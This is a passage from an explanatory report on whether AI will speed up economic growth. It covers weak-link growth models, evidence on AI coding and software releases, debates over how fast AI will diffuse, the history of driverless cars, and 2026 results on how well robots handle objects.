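The same reasoning gives a limit on what unlimited software could do. If machines became infinitely good at tasks that make up a share s of spending, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by:

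[1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 per cent of the American economy. With an elasticity of substitution of one half, unlimited software would raise output by about 2 per cent. Jones (2026) gives this figure to general audiences in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. The March draft uses an elasticity of 0.3, which reduces the gain to 0.9 per cent.

Jones and Tonetti do the same calculation for all cognitive work, which they assume accounts for a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, making machines infinitely good at that work raises output by about 19 per cent, although the figure in their draft is 18.

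Both results cover only the tasks that software or office workers do now. They leave out the many other tasks, including some physical ones, that unlimited software would probably let firms automate. Jones and Tonetti present these calculations as warm-up exercises and simulate the spread of automation separately.

### Growth paths to 2075

In that simulation, automation also speeds up research. Better machines help people find new ideas, the ideas improve machines further, and firms then automate more tasks. Weak links slow this cycle because people still have to do a shrinking set of essential tasks in both production and research.

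The March draft has two scenarios. In one, AI continues the pattern of automation since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Past pattern continues | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Economic growth at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Growth in 2030 | about 2% | just over 6% |
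| Growth in 2040 | just over 2% | nearly 10% |
| Later | 2.5% by 2075 | infinite output shortly before 2060, if no task always needs people |

In the first scenario, incomes in 2060 are only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant, and whether machines can ever do the last few tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years. In the second scenario it makes a very large difference by mid-century, though a model that predicts infinite output is no longer describing a real economy. The second scenario also starts at about twice America's usual growth rate, so its dates make sense only if machines everywhere suddenly begin to improve that fast.

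Later versions show somewhat faster growth. In Jones's slides from May 2026, growth in the second scenario starts at 4.7 per cent and rises to 13 per cent. It reaches 13 per cent in 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later version that uses an elasticity of 0.2.

An economy growing at 13 per cent a year doubles in under six years. That is longer than Binder's doubling time of about a year, but the growth is still faster than China's average of about 10 per cent a year during its long boom. Economists and AI optimists therefore disagree more about when AI could transform the economy than about whether it could. Jones thinks it is distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but only after people have automated the vast majority of weak links.

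### More code but few extra releases

Software development, where AI has advanced quickly, now provides a test of the weak-links argument. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not, and compared the two groups after adoption.

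Researchers counted commits, which are saved changes to a program. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40 per cent. When AI agents that work alongside a programmer were added, the total gain was 140 per cent, and with agents that work on their own it was 180 per cent. But releases, the finished versions that developers publish for users, rose by only 30 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI and human effort, close to the values that Jones and Tonetti use. As a rough illustration, suppose releases depend on coding and on everything else, with that elasticity between the two. If 180 per cent more coding produces 30 per cent more releases, unlimited coding would increase releases by only about 33 per cent in total.

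The gap may partly come from measuring coding by commits. An AI agent may save its work more often than a person would, or write code that the developer later throws away, and both raise the number of commits without adding much useful software. Some projects may also need more time before their next release, in which case part of the gap would be a payoff lag.

In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately but total use did not. The limit here is probably the hours people have each day to use apps, rather than how well developers test and release them.

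The study supports the weak-link argument in general, but not the claim that physical work is the weak link. Reviewing code, testing it and deciding what to release all happen at a computer, so AI may soon do more of this work. If it does, releases could catch up with coding without any progress in robotics.

### When freed workers move to the remaining tasks

Binder points out that workers replaced by AI can do the remaining tasks. The calculation for cognitive work leaves this out because it holds everything outside the automated tasks fixed, as if half of the workforce stopped working.

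If all of them instead move to the remaining human tasks and double the amount of labour on each, output rises by about 48 per cent rather than 19, assuming an elasticity of 0.3 and a third of GDP going to each of cognitive work, other work and capital. The reply is therefore a good objection to that estimate. It makes little difference to the software estimate, because software is too small a part of the economy for its automation to free many workers.

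This objection is weaker against the other results, which already allow workers to move. In the two-sector baseline, the physical workforce grows to between five and six times its original size, but physical output grows to only 2.3 times its original level because the workers share the same equipment. The growth paths to 2075 also assume that people concentrate on the tasks machines can't yet do, yet growth is still slow.

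The reply also works only if people can do the remaining jobs. The United States has roughly 800,000 electricians in a workforce of about 170 million, so former office workers could in principle increase their number many times over. But an electrician's apprenticeship usually takes four or five years, and many office workers could not or would not switch. AI could help by directing beginners through a job, as Forethought imagines. Even then, the gain would happen only once, because eventually there would be no workers left to move.

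### If physical production is not slow

Physical production is slow in the two-sector model because Kording and Marinescu assume that owners cannot profitably replace physical workers with machines. To justify this, they note that the average inflation-adjusted price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, and that the decline is slowing. AI prices, by contrast, have recently halved about every six months.

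However, a robot's price is a poor measure of which jobs it can do. A cheap arm that can only lift trays can't replace the workers on a night shift, while a robot that could do every job in the factory might be worth buying even if it were expensive. Kording and Marinescu reply that if robots became able to replace people at scale, economists could rename the two sectors "human" and "machine" and keep the same equations.

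That is true of the equations, but the forecast would change as robots took over physical tasks. The human sector would shrink and the ceiling would rise, or disappear if no essential human tasks were left. In Jones and Tonetti's model, too, growth eventually explodes if machines can do everything.

A related reply is that robots may be limited more by intelligence than by motors or metal. Kording and Marinescu argue that extra intelligence adds little once a machine is working at its physical limits. But a robot that drops biscuits because of bad control software is far below those limits. If better AI can fix the control, intelligence directly increases physical production, and treating the two as separate inputs, as the model does, is wrong. AI could also design cheaper robots, which would raise the limits.

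Bayesian Investor takes this view further and expects robots to match a typical person's general labour around 2030. He thinks robot software can already learn about as well as people can and mainly needs more computing power and data, while fairly ordinary engineering problems hold back the hardware. He forecasts at least 30 per cent growth by 2040, and believes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones comes from when they each expect human-level robots.

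He is probably right about where the disagreement lies, but his evidence for the date is thin. It relies partly on the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and he simply claims that the pattern extends to physical tasks. These replies hold if AI makes robots that can do most physical work cheaply. If touch, durable hands or safe behaviour around people take decades of separate engineering, it is reasonable to assume that physical production will stay slow until then.

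### Whether past elasticities will hold

The elasticities in both models come mainly from studies of how firms combined labour and capital in the past. One survey of these studies, cited by Jones and Tonetti, gives an average of 0.3, while more recent research finds values between 0.4 and 0.7. None of this research measured the effect of a thousandfold increase in the supply of intelligence.

Firms may find new ways to replace physical inputs with intelligence. A video call can replace a flight, and a good simulation can replace some crash tests. Kording and Marinescu accept that technology could turn physical tasks into virtual ones and raise the elasticity over time. But people still need food, houses and electricity, and intelligence can replace only part of the material and work needed to provide them.

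Some evidence points to a lower elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the task model, part of the measured substitution between labour and capital comes from automation itself, so the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the estimates for labour and capital. The estimate of 0.25 for software, based on current AI tools, is also low, but it may rise as firms reorganise around AI, as factories did around electric motors.

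Small changes in the elasticity have a large effect on potential output when few human tasks remain. The table shows the largest increase in output that unlimited machines could produce if people kept doing tasks that make up a given share of today's spending and no workers moved between tasks.

| Share of spending on human tasks | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2.8 times |
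| 10% | 2.7 times | 32 times |
| 1% | 7.2 times | 1,000 times |

An elasticity of 0.6 instead of 0.3 would therefore allow very large gains, although weak links would still limit them. That limit would disappear only with an elasticity of at least one, and the historical estimates and the new estimate for software are all lower.

Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once machines can do all the work. At that point it does stop determining how much human labour limits output, but energy, land and ores could still limit output, and he expects energy to do so.

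### Weak links in the economy and in industry

The most common examples of tasks that are hard to automate have little to do with factories. Jones and Tonetti suggest that for decades people will still comfort patients with dementia at night, run kindergartens, negotiate delicate business deals, play professional sports and rewire renovated buildings. Only the rewiring and some of the deals seem necessary for making steel or robots. Bayesian Investor similarly predicts that machines will be able to do whichever tasks growth needs.

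A task can therefore hold back total output without holding back industry. Suppose an economy consists of manufactured goods and personal care in equal parts, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. If robots made a hundred times as many goods while the amount of care stayed the same, total output would not quite double. An economist who looked only at GDP would see that a weak link was severely limiting growth, but would miss how much manufacturing had grown.

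The weak links in industry are the jobs that builders, miners, factories and power companies cannot do without. A few such jobs could stop an industrial explosion if robots couldn't do them and firms couldn't train people fast enough. If the number of factories doubled every year, they would soon need more electricians than any country could train.

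## The case that AI will spread at the pace of earlier technologies

A factory also needs managers who will change how it works and officials who will approve it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that however capable AI becomes, such people will set the pace at which it changes the economy. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" too, so they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

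### From a new method to a reorganised factory

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a program that helps people write code. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use the product. Diffusion is its spread through society, which may require firms to reorganise and governments to change laws.

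In the biscuit factory, the invention might be a better way to control robot hands, and the product might be a robot that clears jams on the production line. Adoption happens when the manager buys one. The largest gains may come later, after the firm has redesigned the line and the insurer and safety inspector have agreed to let the robot work alone at night. A laboratory breakthrough directly speeds up only the invention stage.

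Safety concerns slow the later stages most where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic, which sells software to American hospitals, built a tool to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted it. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for example to assess criminal or insurance risk. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because simple methods are easier to check.

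Safety also limits how fast AI can learn from experience. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after playing against itself for a few hours. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road to collect data. Developers of a robot that pours molten metal face a similar limit.

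Even where safety matters less, each firm may have to work out for itself how to use AI, as manufacturers did with electric motors, because much of what a firm knows is unwritten. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor add that institutions can change even more slowly than habits. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise it.

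Narayanan now uses software engineering as his main test case. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a July 2026 interview in Persuasion, he divides the job roughly into thirds: deciding what to build, writing the code, and checking and delivering it. AI already writes most of the code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing, because the other two parts have expanded to fill the time saved. If those two parts had stayed the same and coding had become instantaneous, engineers could have done 50 per cent more work, which is not far from the 30 per cent rise in releases that Demirer and colleagues measured.

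His interviewer, Yascha Mounk, asked why AI would not soon take over the deciding and checking as well. Narayanan's answer was largely that somebody has to be accountable for the result. That may protect some jobs for a long time, but one accountable engineer could supervise a lot of automated work.

### Physical industries and chatbots

Narayanan and Kapoor expect industries to change at different speeds, with the dangerous ones changing slowly. They use the sociologist Karen Levy's account of truck drivers to show how this might happen. Besides driving, truckers inspect their trucks twice a day, secure loads, make repairs, deal with paperwork and sometimes wait hours for a loading bay. AI will take over highway driving long before these other tasks, so the first driverless trucks may still need people at both ends of the journey. In factories, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human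 work to be supervising machines.

People who are much more optimistic about robots also expect resistance in workplaces. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) predicts that the robot revolution will begin in homes, because workers often oppose automation and governments sometimes ban it, while few people would object to a robot loading their dishwasher. It cites experts who expect the first million humanoids in American homes in 5 to 15 years.

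Chatbots are the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain, because hundreds of millions of people adopted them within a few years. The two reply that having access to a tool is different from using it, and that people use AI for only a small share of their working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day.

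At first they dismissed the feeling that AI was spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now think diffusion has probably become slightly faster, because people used to have years to get used to a technology while its price fell, whereas new AI features reach everyone at once.

Use of thinking models reportedly rose sharply after the release of GPT-5, when ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically. People hadn't bothered with the menu of models, and OpenAI removed that obstacle with one update. Similar updates could improve robots that a factory already owns, but the factory must first buy the robots and may have to widen doorways for them.

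### AI use by industry

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks about their use of AI. In the survey period that ended on 3 May 2026, 19.8 per cent of all firms used it, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 39.7 per cent in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9 per cent in finance and insurance, and about 14 per cent in retail. The share had not changed significantly in any of these sectors since December.

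Physical industries mostly rank near the bottom in AI use. The North Carolina Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* ranks industries nationally, using a longer Census survey from the winter of 2025–26. Information, professional services, education and finance lead by a wide margin. Manufacturing is in the lower half, and construction, transport and farming are further behind. In early 2024, when far fewer firms used AI, Census Bureau economists put the share at about 18 per cent in information and 1.4 per cent in construction and farming.

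The share of firms using AI understates the share of workers employed at such firms, because large firms adopt it more often. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18 per cent of firms in the winter survey used AI, but those firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50 to 60 per cent used AI.

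A change in the survey question makes the trend hard to follow. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about use in any business function. About 9 per cent of firms used AI in June 2025, judging by figures from the Federal Reserve (2026), and at least 17 per cent did in December. Much of that apparent doubling probably comes from the new wording. The share has since grown more steadily, to just over 21 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

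The new question is also less informative about physical work. A builder who asks a chatbot to draft a bid counts as an AI user, even if nothing has changed on the building site. A separate survey of workers, in the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026), has the same problem. It showed generative AI use growing fastest in manufacturing over the past year. Some of those users may be engineers on the factory floor, but others are probably in sales or accounts.

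Robot counts come closer to measuring physical work. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 industrial robots installed in 2024, about the same as in each of the previous three years. The number in use rose by 9 per cent that year, a rate that would double the stock in about eight years. Over half of the new robots went to China. Most industrial robots are fixed arms that repeat one task, so these figures measure demand for the older kind of robot, before AI made much difference.

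Robots may be spreading slowly because they are still too expensive. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three quarters of physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3 per cent of all job tasks. If robot prices fall as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10 per cent.

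That forecast depends heavily on the price trend. The average price of humanoids from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The industrial robot prices that Kording and Marinescu cite fell by only about 5 per cent a year. A price drop that takes 40 years at 5 per cent a year would take under four at Unitree's rate. But part of Unitree's fall may come from selling smaller models, and a cheap robot doesn't save money if it fails. *Humanoid robots are coming* stresses that doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years in a dusty factory.

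### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have gone further than any other general physical use of AI, and their history shows several different causes of delay.

| Date | Place | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Pittsburgh | A Carnegie Mellon University van drives itself on roads |
| 2005 | Mojave Desert | Five driverless vehicles complete a 132-mile race course |
| 2009 | California | Google starts the project that becomes Waymo |
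| 2015 | Austin | Google gives a blind man a ride on public streets with nobody else in the car |
| 2020 | Phoenix | Waymo opens rides without a driver to the public |
| 2023 | San Francisco | California lets Waymo charge for driverless rides at any hour |
| 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix | Waymo begins to carry passengers on freeways |

Waymo opened its freeway service on 12 November 2025 (Peers, *Waymo Speeds Up*, 2025). By February 2026 it served San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and Miami, and its cars had driven more than 127 million miles without a human driver, according to the investor Kleiner Perkins' *Waymo* (2026). It then had about 3,000 vehicles. About 70 people were on duty at any moment to help cars that could not interpret a situation, or one for every 43 cars, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo just revealed a crucial statistic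 for scaling its technology*.

Technical limits caused most of the delay in driverless taxis before 2020. Self-driving cars could follow a clear road in the 1980s, but a taxi also has to deal with roadworks, hand signals and a mattress in the road. Each of these events is rare, so developers needed many miles of driving to encounter enough of them. The law was not the main obstacle in Phoenix. Arizona had explicitly allowed cars with nobody at the wheel since 2018, but Waymo kept safety drivers in most of its passenger cars there until 2020.

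Regulation mattered more in other places. San Francisco got a full paid service three years after Phoenix, although its crowded streets were also harder to drive on. Regulators can also withdraw permission. In October 2023 California suspended the permits of Cruise, Waymo's main rival, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's service the following year. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that caution can be good business, since the company with the best safety record became the market leader.

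A similar failure happened in China in 2026, when about 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, leaving some passengers stranded in fast traffic. The government then suspended new robotaxi licences and stopped companies, including Baidu's competitors, from adding cars to their fleets, according to a Semafor bulletin that the journalist Marc Gunther quoted in a comment on his newsletter.

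Mapping adds months to Waymo's launch in each city. The company first sends out cars with human drivers to make a detailed map, then tests its software there. It announced its Miami service in December 2024 and opened it in January 2026. Those 13 months also included testing and preparing depots.

Cost affects the size of a driverless fleet more than the date of its first ride. A laser sensor of the kind on Google's early self-driving cars cost about $75,000, and by 2017 Waymo said it had cut this by 90 per cent. Waymo still has to buy every car and pay for depots and chargers, whereas a ride-hailing company such as Uber uses cars that its drivers already own.

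Once Waymo's cars worked, its fleet grew fast. The fleet had about 1,500 vehicles in May 2025 and doubled in nine months. At that rate it would reach a million in about 2032, though growth usually slows well before a technology reaches such numbers.

### Permits and power lines

Even a company with capable, affordable robots would have to wait for permission to build and for a connection to the electricity grid. The developers of the SunZia power line, which runs about 550 miles from wind farms in New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 15 years getting permission for a project they planned to build in about three. They asked the federal government for a route across public land in 2008. Federal officials approved one in 2015, but New Mexico's utility regulators rejected the plan in 2018. The developers changed the route and got federal approval for it in May 2023. Construction began that September,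 with completion planned for 2026.

SunZia is an extreme case, because a long power line crosses the land of many owners, any of whom can object. A factory on an industrial estate usually has far fewer neighbours who might object. But most new power stations also have to wait. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects completed in 2023 had typically taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting operation, up from less than two years in 2008.

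AI could prepare applications and study their effects on the grid much faster. It could do less about delays from fixed-length public consultations, lawsuits or neighbours who oppose the line. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their newsletter that this pattern is common, because earlier technology has already sped up the parts of a process that computers handle well. The remaining delays are often legal or political.

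A company that could not wait for a grid connection might generate its own electricity, as many factories did in 1909, or build somewhere with easier rules. Grid delays would then raise its costs instead of stopping it, although a private power station needs permits too.

### Replies from those who expect rapid growth

The first of Binder's three replies in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* is that AI workers will join the economy more like skilled labourers than like cars or trains. Firms had to reorganise around early computers, whereas a competent new engineer needs little more than a desk and some instructions. An AI able to do every remote job could read the manuals, ask colleagues questions and learn the firm's habits by itself.

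This is a good reply for office work, because much of the delay that Narayanan and Kapoor describe comes from tools that can't adapt to their users. It is weaker for factories, where the AI still needs a robot, a safe place to put the robot and somebody to take legal responsibility for it. However, AI may spread in manufacturing without old factories adopting it. New companies could build automated plants from the start, as newcomers did with electric mills, and take customers from those that waited.

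Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI must learn each kind of work from experience on the job, so each improvement has to wait for firms to use the previous version. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that an AI with strong general skills would need much less of this experience. If so, it could learn to work in a new factory in weeks, and the two decades that driverless cars needed would be a poor guide to how long other uses of AI will take.

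Binder's second reply extends his argument that competition would make restraint hard to sustain. If one American state bans the robots, factories will move to another and take the profits with them. He accepts that regulation will slow AI down, but expects that some country will always allow it.

Robotaxis are only a weak test of this, because taxi rides can't move to another state. San Francisco lost little when Phoenix had driverless taxis first. Makers of steel or machine tools compete across borders, so a state that delayed would lose business sooner. But nuclear power shows that countries sometimes accept such losses. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France kept its own and China built more. Some countries did say yes, as Binder predicts, but most of the world's electricity still comes from other sources. His argument therefore shows that a worldwide halt is unlikely,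 but not that most countries would move quickly.

Binder's third reply is that slow adoption would only postpone an industrial explosion. Nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and he calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" by comparison. He is right if there is a single delay at the beginning. If investors took five years to trust the robots and the economy then doubled every year, it would reach any given size five years later than it would have without the delay.

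A delay that affects every new factory is different because it also slows growth. In the simple model of construction delays described earlier, an economy that would otherwise double every ten months takes nearly three years to double if each new plant takes five years to permit and build. In 20 years, it would double about seven times instead of 24. Binder's reply also assumes that diffusion takes a few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

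### Whether current evidence separates the two views

Both camps would expect few robots today. Narayanan and Kapoor would point to firms that are slow to change, and Binder to robots that can't yet do most of the work cheaply. Anthropic's estimate of 0.3 per cent supports Binder's explanation, because firms aren't being slow when they turn down unprofitable robots. The Census figures don't settle the question, because the low numbers in construction could come from cautious builders or from chatbots that are little use to bricklayers.

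Narayanan and Kapoor have also made their theory hard to test. They call its core almost a tautology and say that a breakthrough should not cast doubt on it, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve quickly. When the *AI 2027* forecasters, whose scenario describes very rapid AI progress, asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor replied in 2025 that it would look much the same. That is still a fair description of most factories and building sites, but not of programming or mathematics.

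In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. One critic, theahura, argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole debate depends on whether AI will eventually do everything that people can. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an earlier reply, objects that a slow start doesn't prove that AI resembles past technologies. But even an AI that could do everything would need permits, which some countries would grant faster than others.

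Robotaxis are the best available test because they can already do a physical job. The technology has taken 40 years to reach 3,000 cars, counting from the van in Pittsburgh, which favours Narayanan and Kapoor. But it took less than six years from the first public rides in Phoenix, and the last doubling took nine months, which favours Binder. The next few years should be more informative. If the cars keep getting cheaper but fleets stop growing because cities refuse them or passengers stay away, Narayanan and Kapoor will have strong evidence from a physical industry. If fleets keep doubling every year wherever the law allows, the long wait before 2020 will look more like a result of what the cars couldn't yet do than of slow adoption.

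## Can AI do manual work?

Robotaxis drive well enough to carry paying passengers, but most manual work consists of handling objects, and robots are much worse at that. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviewed the evidence on 14 robot tasks. All three navigation tasks had reached at least trial use in the real world. The only one of the eleven handling tasks to get that far was picking and placing mixed goods in warehouses.

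### Why AI learned desk work first

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. Walking feels easier than arithmetic because people are better at it and do most of it unconsciously.

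The paradox explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines, but not how long machines will take to learn them. It also doesn't explain driving well, since driving depends on sight and movement, yet machines have made much more progress with it than with handling objects. Data, practice and simulation explain more of the difference.

Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, which would take one person more than 80,000 years to read without a break. Nobody had kept a similar record of the forces and finger movements people use to pack boxes or tighten bolts, so robot developers have to make one. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real-world movements, or about 11 years. The comparison is crude because an hour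 of camera footage contains far more data than an hour of reading, although much of the footage is repetitive.

Practice is also expensive for robots. A coding system can test a program thousands of times for almost nothing, but when a robot drops a glass, someone has to clean up and replace it. The Toyota Research Institute ran 47,000 attempts in simulation and only 1,800 on real machines when it compared two ways of training robots, according to Rivière and Denain.

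Simulated practice works well for moving around, because a robot can cross a room 10 centimetres off course without harm. It works less well for grasping a glass. The force on a fingertip can go from nothing to a firm push within a fraction of a millimetre, and friction depends on dust, damp and wear that nobody has measured. A robot may learn a grip that works only because the simulated box is slightly stickier than real cardboard. Developers can vary friction and weight at random during practice, so that the robot learns movements that work despite such differences. AI could also help write more accurate simulators long before robots can handle objects well, because that work is done on a computer.

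### How a robot model works

Most leading developers now start with a large model already trained on images, text or video, and then teach it to produce movements. Physical Intelligence, an American start-up, describes a recent example in *π0.7* (2026). The system combines a language model of four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) with a smaller "action expert" of 860 million that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

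Part of a robot's AI model has to be fast because the arm must keep moving smoothly while objects slip and new camera images arrive. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on these models, points out that a robot cannot slowly write out its next motor command the way a chatbot writes a sentence.

When somebody asks the robot to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a planning model first divides the job into steps, such as opening the basket. A second model generates a picture of how the scene should look after each step. π0.7 uses the instruction, the picture and the current camera views to produce a short series of movements. The robot's motors carry these out, and π0.7 then receives new camera views.

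Training a robot usually begins with demonstrations. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) quotes his colleague Benjie Holson's description of the method. A person operates the robot with a headset, or by moving a matching pair of arms, and repeats an action of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. An AI model then learns to imitate the recordings. Some skills need many more demonstrations. Google DeepMind recorded 2,000 of lacing a shoe and achieved a 70 per cent success rate. For a messier version of the task, it recorded 3,000 and achieved 40 per cent.

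A robot trained only to imitate its human operator rarely becomes better than the operator. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises by itself and its model learns from which attempts go well. Physical Intelligence used this method to train separate specialist models for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It then trained another model, π0.7, on the specialists' attempts, labelled for speed and quality so that π0.7 could learn from poor attempts without copying them. By the company's own measurements, π0.7 matched the specialist models. Other companies rely more on simulation or on video of people working.

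Physical Intelligence had not recorded any demonstrations of the air fryer task. After a long search of the training data, the company found only two recordings of its robots closing an air fryer, plus some from a public collection. π0.7 did part of the job after a few false starts when given a single command. It did much better when a person told it what to do at each step, and after several such sessions the company could train the planning model to give the instructions instead.

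In another test, π0.7 folded T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although its training data had no examples of those arms folding laundry. It succeeded as often as expert human operators who were also folding with those arms for the first time. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience controlling robots, but they had to use clumsy grippers, so the test did not compare π0.7 with people folding by hand.

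### What robots can do in 2026

The table gives some of the best results that Rivière and Denain found in early 2026. They ran no tests themselves. The warehouse figure comes from interviews with roboticists, and the others come mostly from developers.

| Task | Success rate | Speed compared with a person | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking mixed warehouse goods | over 99% | close to equal | fixed arm, no people nearby |
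| Folding napkins | 99.4% | about 60% | 24-hour run, uniform items |
| Sorting packages | about 95% | about 25% | one-hour unedited video |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | about 20% | household robot |
| Folding jeans | 75% | 10% or less | household robot |
| Plugging in rigid connectors | 100% | 27 seconds each | ports in easy reach |
| Threading shoelaces | 83% | about 20% | no test on other shoes |
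| "Robot Olympics" tasks, such as using a key | 52% on average | about 20% for the key | extra training for each task |

Rivière and Denain think the main obstacle is poor transfer, because a robot that has learned to handle one lock or one kitchen often can't handle another. Warehouses suit robots because the owner can keep the surroundings the same. Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller obstacle, since a slow robot can work 20 hours a day.

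Some businesses now pay for robots to do manual work. DYNA Robotics says its machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that 99 per cent were good enough. According to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026), Physical Intelligence claims that its model ran a laundry robot without help 92 per cent of the time, and packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse. At 92 per cent, somebody would have to help the robot for about 38 minutes of an eight-hour shift. That may be profitable if one person can watch ten robots, but the 92 per cent figure doesn't measure how well the robot folded the clothes.

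Research papers describe their tests in more detail, although researchers usually test their own models. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) reports results on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated household tasks. The model completed 80.8 per cent of simple tasks of a kind it had trained on, 60.0 per cent of familiar tasks with several steps and 30.6 per cent of unfamiliar ones. The drop from simple tasks to familiar tasks with several steps could be due to the number of steps alone, since a robot that succeeds at each step 80.8 per cent of the time completes two in a row 65 per cent of the time and three 53 per cent. The further drop on unfamiliar tasks suggests that the model has trouble combining skills in new ways.

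New objects seem to cause less trouble. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), real robot arms succeeded 92.5 per cent of the time on short, familiar tasks and 90 per cent when the objects were new. But the paper reports only ten trials of each task, and nine successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. To be reasonably sure that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a factory would need to see about 3,000 successes in a row. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) reports that a high score on familiar tasks is poor evidence of how a robot will perform when the lighting, the table and the surrounding objects change together.

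Comparisons between rival models are even less reliable. An earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, averaged 65 per cent on four real tasks in *World Dreamer v5-lite*, but less than 40 per cent on seven others in *LM-X* (2026). The model presented in *LM-X* scored 73.5 per cent. Both results for π0.5 may be accurate, since the tasks were different, but they show how much a developer's choice of tasks can affect a rival's score. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began letting outside developers run its latest models on their own robots, which should make independent tests easier.

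### General AI models at the controls

The models above learned specifically to control robots. If AGI is going to lead to capable robots, general models should also be able to control them. *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li et al., 2026) tested this with models from five companies on 84 simulated tasks. The models could view camera images, do calculations and send commands to the robot.

| Type of task | Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Solved by any of the five models |
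|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arms and hands | 38 | 9 | 7 | 11 |
| Mobile robots with arms | 20 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Walking and balance | 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Driving | 11 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flying | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 13 | 21 |

The other three models, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved only one or two tasks each.

Some of the successes were impressive. While plugging in a charger, Astra tried to tilt the camera on its idle arm to check the alignment. The software rejected the command, so Astra moved that arm closer, tried again, and plugged in the charger. Opus 5.5 used control theory to steady a load hanging from a drone.

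Many failures came from losing track of the task. Kimi K3 knocked over a bottle it was supposed to pour from and never managed to pick it up. In a sweeping task, it treated the task as finished and spent the rest of the time raising and lowering an empty arm. It spent an entire vegetable-chopping task trying to get into the kitchen.

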